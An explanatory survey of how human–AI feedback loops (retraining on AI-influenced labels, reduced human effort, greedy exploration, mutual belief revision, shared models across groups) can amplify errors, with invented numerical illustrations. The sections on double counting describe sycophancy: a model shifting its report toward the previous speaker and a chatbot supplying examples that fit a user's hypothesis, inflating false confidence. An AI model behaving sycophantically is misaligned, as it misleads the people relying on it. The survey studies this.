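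The best evidence on many rounds of retraining comes from simulations without people. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) retrained an image classifier 90 times while its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures. The classifier itself labelled either 50% or 80% of the new pictures. The share of pictures it classified as dogs rose over the rounds, and rose faster when it labelled more of the data. As with the faces, accuracy increased along with bias. Overall accuracy improved by 2.4% when the classifier labelled 50% of the new pictures and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%, because it had more data to learn from.

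### Simulated hospitals

Clinical simulations add the model's own mistakes as a source of shared error, one that was absent from people's unaided judgement. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. Wrong predictions of survival have no effect, but a false prediction of death is recorded as a death if the doctor trusts it, as in their 2022 simulation.

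Without this feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they trained on the earliest years and never updated. With the feedback and full trust, the old model did better. A hospital in this position therefore loses some performance either by retraining on data affected by the feedback or by keeping an outdated model.

The damage did not show up in AUC, the usual summary statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Over repeated updates of one model, AUC stayed level while the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its risk threshold for predicting death became less and less appropriate. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold so that the model wrongly predicted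 death for exactly 20% of recorded survivors, as a careful hospital might. But the records listed some survivors as dead, so the model met the 20% target on the hospital's data and exceeded it by more and more on data without those errors.

False alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less, accepting its predictions only some of the time. How often the doctors raised false alarms themselves made little difference. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its rate of false alarms grew. This helped with one learning algorithm but not with another, and it optimistically assumed that doctors knew the model's error rate on clean data.

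Adam and colleagues returned to the same hospital's data in 2022 and found that the pattern of the false labels matters as well as their number. They compared a model with 20% false alarms, half of which doctors rejected at random, with a model that had 10% false alarms and doctors who rejected none. Both produced about the same number of false labels at the first update, yet the first loop deteriorated much less. Random rejections leave some correct labels among patients of every kind. Without rejections, all the patients the model is wrong about get the wrong label, so the next model has no correct labels for those patients to learn from. Adam and colleagues also tried several methods for finding mislabelled patients and found these systematic errors harder to detect than random ones.

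With 20% false alarms, a neural network with four hidden layers, which could fit the false labels of small groups of patients, lost far more accuracy over the years than a simple logistic regression. At 10%, the difference was unclear. Standard techniques for restraining a network, such as randomly switching off parts of it during training, also reduced the damage substantially. In terms of the illustration, a restrained model has to pool similar types of case, so correct labels for similar types may outweigh a shared error about a small one. However, the model may also miss real differences between the types.

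These simulations are deliberately pessimistic. Most of the 2022 experiments assume that every false alarm becomes a death in the records, but clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 CHARTwatch alerts that Colacci and colleagues studied. Correct alerts can also distort the labels, by prompting treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that, as a result, a model that replaces a risk score already guiding treatment is miscalibrated. Doctors can't prevent this error by rejecting false alarms, because it comes from correct alerts.

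Shared errors can also start with which patients doctors test. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how beliefs about who is at risk affect who gets a diagnosis. If doctors think a disease is rare in women, they may test fewer women and record fewer cases, and the records then appear to confirm the belief. A model trained on those records will spread the belief to doctors who didn't already hold it.

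### When learners pass on their own assumptions

A learning algorithm also adds errors that weren't in anyone's labels. Cognitive scientists have studied this in *iterated learning*, a chain in which each learner forms a hypothesis from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) assumes that every learner starts with the same *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible hypotheses before seeing any examples, and updates it correctly.

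Griffiths and Kalish give the case of two languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner who hears language A ends up speaking B with probability 0.1, and one who hears B ends up speaking A with probability 0.3. In the long run a learner speaks A with probability 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75%, whichever language the chain began with, and each generation removes 40% of the remaining distance to that figure. Griffiths and Kalish prove that if learners choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their updated probabilities, the long-run probabilities equal the learners' prior. Giving each learner more examples doesn't change this end point. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the result depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. *Iterated Learning* (2007) confirmed that the chains approach the learners' own biases, in an experiment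 where people learned mathematical functions from each other.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to language models that learn from each other's output. They prove that when each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, the chain of learners settles on one that the prior favours, even if only slightly. Ruling out bad hypotheses in every generation, for example by testing them on a task, limits the chain to those that pass.

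Unlike these chains, a retraining loop takes in new information at each cycle, because people still look at real cases. The loop most resembles the chains when staff accept nearly every suggestion. Hardt's penalty on large predictions, for instance, acts like a prior belief that predictions should be near zero. If people copy the model exactly, each retraining with the penalty shrinks the predictions a little further until they reach zero, even though no person ever believed that zero was the answer.

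### Counting shared errors before training

Before training a model, a company can estimate the effect of majority learning from a set of verified cases and several people's unaided answers to each. It can compare the average person's accuracy with the accuracy of the most common answer. If the most common answer is much more accurate, most errors are scattered and training will probably remove many of them. The company can also list the cases in which the most common answer is wrong, because training would make those errors worse. Five answers per case are too few for a precise estimate. In the illustration, the majority of five would be right 73% of the time, not 80%. After training, the company should score the model on each kind of error separately, as Glickman and Sharot did with accuracy and bias.

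Some errors can be inferred from disagreement between annotators, without the verified cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a method from 1979 that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, which separates an annotator's systematic bias from random slips. The method works well when one doctor reads scans differently from the rest. But if most doctors share an error, the estimated "true" label will contain it, and the few who were right will look unreliable.

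## Checking whether people keep working at the problem and trying alternatives

A quality curve describes how people respond to models at one point in time, but their response can change while the loop runs, and retraining can magnify a small change. If assisted quality is 0.4 + 0.5u, the loop settles at 0.80. If doctors then become less careful and their decisions get worse by 0.05 with any model, the loop settles at 0.70. The end point falls by the drop in the curve divided by one minus the curve's slope, which here is twice the drop.

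The curve can fall because people put in less effort or stop trying alternatives to what the model suggests. It can also rise if a good model teaches people something they remember.

### When advice replaces effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic theory in which accurate advice reduces what a community knows. In this theory, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor needs to know about diseases and treatments as well as about the patient, and knowing the patient's symptoms is useless without understanding the disease.

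Each period has four steps:

1. A new group of people inherits the community's stock of general knowledge, X.
2. Each person chooses how much effort to make. Effort teaches them about their own case and also produces a little general knowledge that others can use later.
3. An AI system advises each person on their own case. It adds nothing to general knowledge.
4. The community pools everyone's contributions to general knowledge. Meanwhile the world changes, so some of what it knew goes out of date.

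When people decide how much effort to make, they ignore what it adds to the shared stock of knowledge, because only others benefit from that. Accurate advice makes effort less worthwhile, since it already supplies most of what a person would have found out. A large stock makes effort more worthwhile, since the details of a case are more useful to someone who understands the disease. If advice reduces effort, the stock shrinks, which reduces effort further.

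The theory measures knowledge as *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If E is the total contribution from everyone's effort and Σ² is the variance that a period of change adds, the next stock is

X<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X<sub>t</sub> + E)).

Whether the stock, X, can collapse to zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero is an attracting fixed point if the elasticity is above 4. When X is close to zero, the contributions needed to keep it constant are proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of 5, effort is proportional to X<sup>2.5</sup>. As X shrinks, X<sup>2.5</sup> shrinks faster than X², and people no longer contribute enough to replace what goes out of date.

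When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice lowers the stock of general knowledge, but any community that starts with some knowledge keeps some. When the elasticity is above 4 and advice is moderately accurate, the stock settles at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends with no general knowledge, however much it had at first.

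### An illustration of the trade-off

The figures below apply the theory's equations to invented settings. The elasticity is 5, Σ² is 1, and a decision succeeds only if the person is close enough to the truth about both the general question and their own case. The stock cannot exceed 1 and is 0.90 before any advice. People start with a precision of 1 about their own case, and the first column shows how much precision the advice adds. Each person's effort is so small that it barely affects their own result, but a large population's contributions add up.

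| Precision of advice | Success when advice first arrives | Long-run stock | Long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.9% | 0.90 | 44.9% |
| 0.1 | 46.4% | 0.84 | 45.2% |
| 0.2 | 47.8% | 0.75 | 44.5% |
| 0.3 | 49.0% | 0.60 | 41.9% |
| 0.4 | 50.2% | 0.33 | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 0 | 0% |

Better advice always helps at first, but long-run success is highest at a precision of about 0.1. Each improvement in the advice adds slightly less than the one before, while the loss of general knowledge does more and more damage as that knowledge shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak if people know enough about their own case to begin with. The peak can be at zero precision, in which case any advice does harm in the long run.

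In this example, the stock collapses abruptly once precision passes about 0.41. It settles at about 0.24 when precision is just below that level and goes to zero when precision is just above it. With advice of precision 0.5, success is 51.2% in the first period, 44.8% in the second and 41.1% in the third, so a trial in the first period would show the benefit of the advice but not the later decline.

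Complete collapse is a much less robust result than decline. Suppose some source adds 0.01 to the stock each period regardless of anyone's effort, which is about a thousandth of the 8.1 that people contributed each period before the advice. With advice of precision 0.5, the stock then settles at about 0.16 instead of zero, and 24% of decisions succeed. Acemoglu and colleagues, who call such an inflow "synthetic data", prove that any steady inflow rules out a stock of zero, though more accurate advice still lowers both the stock and people's effort. They have in mind fields where a machine can check its own results, such as games and formal proofs. In a hospital, compulsory autopsies could serve the same purpose.

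They also derive a policy for a regulator who can make the advice less accurate. If the stock has fallen too far, the regulator first withholds the advice so that people rebuild the stock by their own effort, then allows advice up to the most beneficial accuracy. A hospital would find it hard to justify giving today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones. Better pooling of what people learn doesn't require giving anyone worse advice, and in the theory it always raises long-run welfare.

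Unlike a model in a retraining loop, the AI in this theory stays equally accurate however little people know. If it learned from people's decisions, its advice would get worse as they became careless. If people noticed, they might start working harder, which would limit the decline. Otherwise, they would lose good advice as well as general knowledge.

### Evidence on effort and skill

An elasticity of 4 is very high. At that level, a 10% fall in the reward for effort would make people cut their effort by about a third. In the knapsack experiment, larger bonuses did not detectably improve people's solutions. This suggests a low elasticity, although participants may have worked harder without finding better solutions. The professionals in Merali's study are a better example of advice replacing effort, since those with stronger models produced work no better than those with weaker ones.

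People's habits may also change slowly. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an AI assistant. Use changed significantly across the population, but the trends for individual users were much weaker. So a company that sees its average user become less careful should check whether the same people have changed or new people have joined.

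Acemoglu and colleagues cite two papers with evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI can answer their questions. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well.

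These findings support the first half of the mechanism, in which advice replaces effort that would have helped others. They don't test the second half, in which a smaller public stock of knowledge discourages further effort. They also don't show that effort is elastic enough to cause a collapse, because contributions would fall at any elasticity above zero. Some of the lost contributions may also have been routine questions whose answers added little to what the community knew.

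The evidence on skill is mixed too. Among the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues review, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. But *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background on a customer's problem. Advice that explains the problem may encourage effort because it adds to people's understanding, while a ready-made answer replaces it. A hospital could try showing doctors why a clot is possible before showing them a diagnosis.

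A company can look for such changes among its own staff by recording their answers before they see the model's suggestion, as Glickman and Sharot did, and scoring those answers on verified cases in each cycle. If the scores fall, the company can give some staff more time or a bonus for correct answers. They had probably reduced their effort if this restores their accuracy; if it doesn't, they may have lost the skill, and they will need practice without the model.

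### When nobody tries the better option

People may also work hard and never try the better option. In the blood clot example, the doctor can discover that "pneumonia" is wrong only by ordering a scan, which the suggestion makes seem unnecessary. If no doctor scans such patients, their records will contain no clots for the next model to learn from.

Computer scientists call trying an uncertain option *exploration*, and call a method *greedy* if it always picks the option that looks best so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a classic case in which a greedy method fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one treatment works for 80% of patients and another for 60%. A hospital tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the higher success rate. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the better treatment fails in its only trial while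 the worse one succeeds. The better treatment's success rate is then zero, and the other's will always be above zero because it has worked once, so the hospital never tries the better treatment again. This can happen even though the hospital sees the true result of every treatment it gives.

People who experiment for their own benefit may still explore too little for the group to find the better option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies people who arrive one after another, see all earlier results and make several decisions each. They have some reason to experiment, since they can use what they learn in their remaining decisions. If each option always gave the same result, and people cared only about their best result, the first person would try both options and everyone after them would know which was better. But when results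 vary randomly, the probability that the group permanently abandons the better option is above zero in every case the theory covers, however many decisions each person makes.

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues) extends this work to an AI system that its developer retrains on interactions with users. Users adapt to the system, but their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the retraining is greedy. Even when the AI and its users have the same interests, the loop can settle on a result worse than the best they could achieve together. This too has a positive probability in every case the theory covers. In some cases the result is strictly worse than the starting point.

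Shared interests can fail to produce the best result, as an invented example shows. Suppose doctors can send a model either short or detailed notes about a patient. The current model learned from short notes and gives useful answers to 70% of them, but to only 50% of detailed ones. With enough detailed notes in its training data, it could give useful answers to 90% of those. Doctors get the best results today by writing short notes, so the next training set also contains only short notes, and the rate of useful answers stays at 70%.

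A variation on the treatment example shows how a loop can end up worse than it began. The hospital starts with the treatment that works for 80% of patients, and it knows from long experience that the other works for 60%. It switches permanently if the first treatment's record ever drops below 60%. The chance of this within the first two patients is 36%, because the first treatment may fail at once (20%) or succeed once and then fail (16%). A decline like this can happen only if somebody misjudges an alternative or if the users and the model change at the same time. If they took turns, and each switched only to something that really served users better, the shared result could never get worse.

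These theorems show that failure is always possible, but its probability may be tiny. Slivkins and colleagues also characterise when the greedy method succeeds for problems with a finite number of possibilities. It needs no deliberate exploration if learning the true performance of any inferior option is enough to identify it as inferior. For instance, if doctors at the hospital knew that the two success rates added up to 140%, and learned that one treatment worked for 60% of patients, they would know that the other worked for 80%. A company may be able to use outside knowledge in a similar way. If a specialist clinic with comparable patients diagnoses 90% of them correctly, a loop that has settled at 80% could do better. Varied cases can also help, because doctors may learn about an option from patients for whom it already looks best, but only if what they learn applies to other patients.

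If people don't try alternatives on their own, somebody has to try them deliberately. In Microsoft Research's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, researchers reserved some places in a list of film recommendations for randomly chosen films. A limited number of these places had little effect on users' short-term satisfaction and engagement, but with more of them, people used the system much less, which left it with less feedback to learn from. A hospital can't choose treatments at random, but it could order scans for a small random sample of the patients whom the model classifies as clear cases of pneumonia.

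Less effort can also mean less exploration. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models users who either accept an AI's default output or work to get something closer to what they want. When the AI trains on the results, the outputs of users who make the effort help keep it from producing the same thing for everyone. This variety matters for discovery because, as *NOVA* (2026) shows, a system that retrains only on outputs people have already accepted may lose any chance it had of ever producing a valuable answer that nobody has found yet.

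### When people learn from a machine and remember

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* offers the most encouraging evidence about lasting changes in people. In the experiment, 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network to earn points. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the 400-point links later. People rarely discover this strategy because they avoid losses.

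The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. During five minutes of practice, the people in that generation worked through six networks, while the machines worked through 1,000 and found the best strategy. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing on their own. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

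In the second generation, 90% of the players in the mixed populations chose to learn from a machine. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the fifteen mixed populations, long after the machines were gone. In the other six, it spread to people but later disappeared. Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Between 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation of the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, so many of the people who used it also understood it.

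Players in the mixed populations earned about 405 points more than those in the all-human populations in the second generation, but only 229 more by the fifth. In simulations, the machines' contribution disappeared when learners copied a random player instead of the one with the highest score. Populations preserved the discovery because learners could see which players did well.

Without such scores, doctors may copy a confident colleague as readily as an accurate one. The machines also found the strategy by trial and error with a true score, whereas a diagnostic model in a retraining loop learns from doctors' decisions. An individual doctor might still learn something from such a model that most colleagues know, but the model is less likely to discover something that none of them know.

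### Updates that break learned trust

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if it makes new errors where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays come from adults and half from children (all numbers here are invented). The old model is always right about adults but right about only 60% of children. Doctors have learned to accept its answers for adults and to read children's X-rays themselves, which they do with 90% accuracy.

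| | Adults | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Doctors with old model | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| New model alone | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Doctors with new model, old habits | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Doctors with new model, new habits | 94% | 98% | 96% |

The new model is 16 points more accurate than the old one, but the doctors' accuracy falls by 3 points until they change their habits. If the company retrains before then, it trains on these worse labels. A company that updates its model every month may never give doctors enough time to adjust, because each update can change where the model makes errors.

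Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They propose training the new model with an extra penalty for errors the old one did not make. In a retraining loop, however, the company knows whether the old model was correct only in cases where it has checked the truth. If it treats doctors' decisions as the correct answers instead, the penalty will also preserve the old model's mistakes wherever doctors accepted them.

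## When people and models revise their beliefs in response to each other

A doctor and a model could exchange predictions about the same patient several times, each revising in response to the other. This might combine what the model learned from thousands of records with what the doctor noticed at the bedside. It might also make both more confident when neither has new evidence.

### Agreement between one person and one model

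Aumann's agreement theorem, from 1976, concerns two people who start with the same correct beliefs, observe different things and revise by the rules of probability. It implies that their resulting estimates are equal if those estimates are *common knowledge*, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. If the estimates differed, each person would know that the other had seen something relevant and would have reason to revise. The two can take turns stating their estimates and revising them. Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of turns needed to come close to agreement does not depend on how much information each person has.

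No doctor or model can do these calculations perfectly. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, therefore replace perfect rationality with a condition that a company could check from data. Applied to the blood clot example, their procedure is:

1. The model receives the patient's record, and the doctor examines the patient.
2. The model gives a probability that the patient has a clot.
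3. The doctor replies with their own probability.
4. The two alternate until consecutive probabilities differ by less than some tolerance, ε.
5. Both learn the true diagnosis, and the next patient arrives.

The condition is called *conversation calibration*. Among patients for whom the doctor estimated a 40% chance of a clot and the model then estimated 60%, about 60% must turn out to have one. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates, in every round, whether the model is responding to the doctor or the doctor to the model.

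Under this condition, every revision improves accuracy. Suppose the model gives each patient in a group a 40% chance of having a clot, and 40% of them do. The doctor then correctly estimates 70% for half of the group and 10% for the other half. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.15. This drop of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the gap between the model's estimate and the doctor's. In general, each round lowers the average squared error by the average squared gap.

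The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so large gaps can't continue for many rounds. Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor and the model come within ε of each other, for all but a share δ of patients, in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Coming within 10 percentage points for 90% of patients, for example, takes at most 1,000 rounds. That is too many to be practical, but a conversation can approach this limit only if it keeps improving the predictions. If the two exchange recommended actions, such as "order a scan", the limit is 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse one party thinks the other's recommendation is than its own.

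A company can convert any model into one that meets the condition, whoever it works with. Doctors have to meet it on their own.

The last step of the procedure is a bigger obstacle because it requires the true answer after every case. A company without the true answers could calibrate the model to doctors' final diagnoses, but the theorem would then guarantee accuracy only relative to those diagnoses.

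### When agreement pools the evidence

Two parties can agree on a prediction while leaving most of their combined information unused. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits, which can be restated in terms of genes. Suppose a drug helps only patients who have both or neither of two gene variants, and half of all patients have each variant, independently. The doctor has a patient's test result for one variant, and the model has the result for the other. Each predicts a 50% chance that the drug will help, so they agree at once, even though the two results together determine whether it will.

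This can't happen when the two parties' information is *substitutable*, meaning each party's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's, as with two blood tests for the same protein. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that two such parties who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) extends this to n parties. If no party could add more than a small amount of information, ε, to what has already been revealed, then at most n × ε remains unshared.

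Collina and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a more general condition. Whenever some formula that uses both parties' information can beat a constant guess, one party alone must also be able to beat the constant guess, if only slightly. The gene example violates this condition because neither variant is useful without the other. Formulas that add a separate contribution from each fact satisfy it. Two ideal Bayesians who agree are therefore always at least as accurate as the best formula of that kind.

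What the parties exchange also matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a task that can be told as a medical case. The chance that a treatment will work depends on three yes-or-no facts. The doctor knows the first and third, and the model knows the second. From the first fact, the doctor estimates 70%. The model's fact lowers this to 55%, though the opposite fact would have raised it to 85%. When the doctor sees 55%, they can work out the second fact, which tells them how to interpret the third. The estimate then falls to 45%, so they decide against the treatment.

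Suppose instead that they exchange only recommendations. The doctor recommends treatment, and so does the model. Because the model would recommend treatment at either 55% or 85%, the doctor learns nothing from its recommendation and continues to recommend treatment. With these numbers, Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging recommendations leads to the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. A company that records only whether staff accepted a suggestion loses information in the same way.

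Shi and colleagues also tested the two kinds of message without human participants, using mazes that two AI agents each saw only in part. Exchanging probabilities worked better when the probabilities were calibrated. Language models that stated probabilities often did no better than ones that exchanged actions, until the researchers corrected the probabilities using known answers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

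Shi and colleagues analyse *sycophancy*, a distortion in which a report moves towards whatever the previous speaker said. In the treatment example, suppose the model moves only half as far from 50% as it should, then adds the doctor's entire 20-point lean. It reports 72.5% instead of 55%. The doctor, who expects either 55% or 85%, takes the figure to mean 85% and ends up at 95%. The correct estimate from all three facts is still 45%, but the doctor has mistaken part of their own opinion, repeated by the model, for new evidence.

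The arithmetic of such errors is easiest in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Suppose that a clot is as likely as not at first. The model's evidence alone would justify 70%, which is log-odds of 0.85, and the doctor's alone would justify 60%, or 0.41. The correct total is 1.25, or 78%. To stay there, each party must subtract what it has already contributed before adding the other's statement to its own evidence. If neither does, the same evidence comes in again at every turn:

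| Turn | Log-odds, evidence counted once | Probability | Log-odds, evidence counted repeatedly | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 | 70% |
| Doctor | 1.25 | 78% | 1.25 | 78% |
| Model | 1.25 | 78% | 2.10 | 89% |
| Doctor | 1.25 | 78% | 2.51 | 92% |
| Model | 1.25 | 78% | 3.35 | 97% |
| Doctor | 1.25 | 78% | 3.76 | 98% |

After three exchanges, the person and the model are 98% sure of their answer, though the evidence justifies only 78% confidence. If the evidence were misleading, they would be just as sure of the wrong answer.

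A person who reasons carefully can still be misled if they misjudge where a statement came from. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If they treat the examples as independent evidence, updating correctly makes them more confident but no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but believes the chatbot is impartial, and shows that this user can become nearly certain of something false.

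Retraining can cause the same error over many patients. Suppose 60% of patients with certain symptoms have a clot, and doctors working alone diagnose a clot in 60% of cases. If they add the model's log-odds to their own at full weight (a feedback strength of 1), a model that gives 60% leads them to diagnose a clot in 69% of cases. The next three models, each retrained on the latest diagnoses, give 69%, 77% and 84%, although 60% of these patients still have a clot.

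### Keeping track of where evidence came from

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether language models can avoid double counting when told the *provenance* of each report, meaning the observation it is based on. In one example, a valve has a 65% prior chance of being open. Ava, who has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and also writes "open" without taking a measurement.

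Under the study's assumptions, Ava's report triples the odds and raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report should not change it. If Cleo had made an independent measurement and were as reliable as Ava, the probability would rise to 94%.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. The ordinary method used correct probabilities for separate examples. The new method also penalised a model for changing its answer when a report added no evidence, and for changing it by the wrong amount when a report did add evidence.

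After ordinary training, repeating one observation eight times in a row moved the models' log-odds by an average of 1.0 and 1.1, enough to change a probability of 50% to about 73% or 27%. With the new method, the average movement was about 0.1. The models still reacted to new measurements, so they had not simply become unresponsive. After ordinary training, the difference between their responses to a copied report and to a new measurement by the same person was only 3% and 7% of what it should have been. With the new method, it was 78% and 77%.

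Huang and colleagues then simulated a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, a program added the model's latest answer to its input, followed by one to three repetitions attributed to people. The program added more repetitions when the model was more confident. The new method reduced the unjustified movement from 1.33 to 0.38 in one model and from 1.10 to 0.10 in the other. But a fixed rule simulated the people, so the test doesn't show how often real users repeat an AI's claims or how they describe the source.

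The method also relies on knowing correctly where each observation came from. If a new observation is mistaken for a copy of the model's suggestion, the model will ignore real evidence. Medical records rarely make clear which observations are new and which are copies. A hospital could record what the doctor thought before seeing the suggestion and whether they ordered a new test afterwards. The model would then treat "clot, confirmed by scan" as new evidence and "clot, as suggested" as a copy.

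### How much people actually revise

Runaway confidence requires people to respond strongly to what they are told. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, people saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

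The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. On average, ratings moved about half as far as they should have under a standard Bayesian calculation (a slope of 0.49). Among only the ratings that moved, the slope was 0.95, but leaving out unchanged ratings selects the trials with the strongest reactions, so this figure doesn't show that people revised almost perfectly whenever they revised. People may also have left a rating unchanged because they did not bother to report a small change of mind.

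People were more likely to change their ratings when the result surprised them. Some people never changed their ratings in 30 trials, and lack of surprise does not explain this, because the feedback they saw was just as far from their ratings as it was for other people. By the end of a task, their ratings were off from the AI's actual accuracy by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

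These ratings are about the AI's reliability, so they don't directly show how a doctor would revise a diagnosis. If doctors are similarly reluctant to revise, false confidence would grow more slowly. The agreement protocol would also not work, because a doctor who answers 40% whether the model gives 20% or 80% is not calibrated if the patients given 80% have clots more often.

### Many people who share one model

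People who consult the same model also influence each other. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the *DeGroot model*, a standard description of how opinions spread. Each person starts with one private, noisy observation of an unknown quantity. In each period, they replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, they eventually reach a consensus equal to a weighted average of the original observations.

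All the observations are equally good, so the best estimate gives them equal weight. The *learning gap* is the distance between the consensus and this best estimate. It arises because some people are more widely heard than others.

In a hypothetical population, the majority group is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to an outsider. If the majority's observations average 100 and the minority's average 0, the best estimate is 66.7. The population's long-run estimate is 75.9, which is 9.2 too high, because majority members mostly hear from each other while minority members hear a good deal from the majority.

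Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI system that learns from people's current beliefs:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A lower ρ means faster updating. The *training weights* determine how much each group's beliefs count in the average. In each period, people take a share of their new belief from the AI's output and the rest from the people around them.

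The paper's equations give the following learning gaps for the two groups above. Each column is a different pattern of reliance on the AI:

| Updating | Training weight on majority | Majority takes 5% from the AI, minority 95% | Majority takes 95%, minority 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 50% | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 60% | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 67% | 13.2 | 5.0 |
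| Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 67% | 5.7 | 1.3 |

With fast updating, no training weight reduces the gap under both patterns. A weight of 60% or more widens the gap under the first pattern, and a weight of 60% or less widens it under the second. The group that relies less on the AI holds on to its own views, and the AI is then trained on them. Correcting for this requires knowing which group that is. With slow updating, a weight equal to the majority's share of the population reduces the gap under both patterns.

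Slow updating helps because the AI's first output is an average of the original observations, made before people have influenced each other. A slow system keeps that average long enough for people to move towards it, whereas a fast one soon replaces it with beliefs that already reflect who listens to whom.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for a broad range of cases. They ask whether some range of training weights would reduce the gap whatever the two groups' levels of reliance, and at every level of segregation in an interval that includes strong segregation. Such a range exists above a threshold value of ρ but not below it.

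This is a very demanding test, and a company that knows who uses its system could do better. If both groups rely on the AI equally, the consensus in the paper's formula falls between the one people would reach without AI and the one the training weights imply. Weights that match the groups' sizes then reduce the gap at any speed.

Favouring the minority is riskier. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when both groups rely on the AI equally and lightly, training weights that favour the minority help only at intermediate levels of segregation. If the groups mix freely, there is little bias to correct, so the AI overcorrects. If they hardly communicate, the AI becomes their main connection, and the consensus weights the groups much as the training does.

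They also compare one global system with several local ones. Here there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each local system learns only from the group informed about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Suppose each group takes 50% of its belief from the system for its own topic and 20% from the system for the other, with ρ at 0.5. The informed group's weight in the consensus then rises from 76% without AI to 92% on the majority's topic, and from 24% to 72% on the minority's topic.

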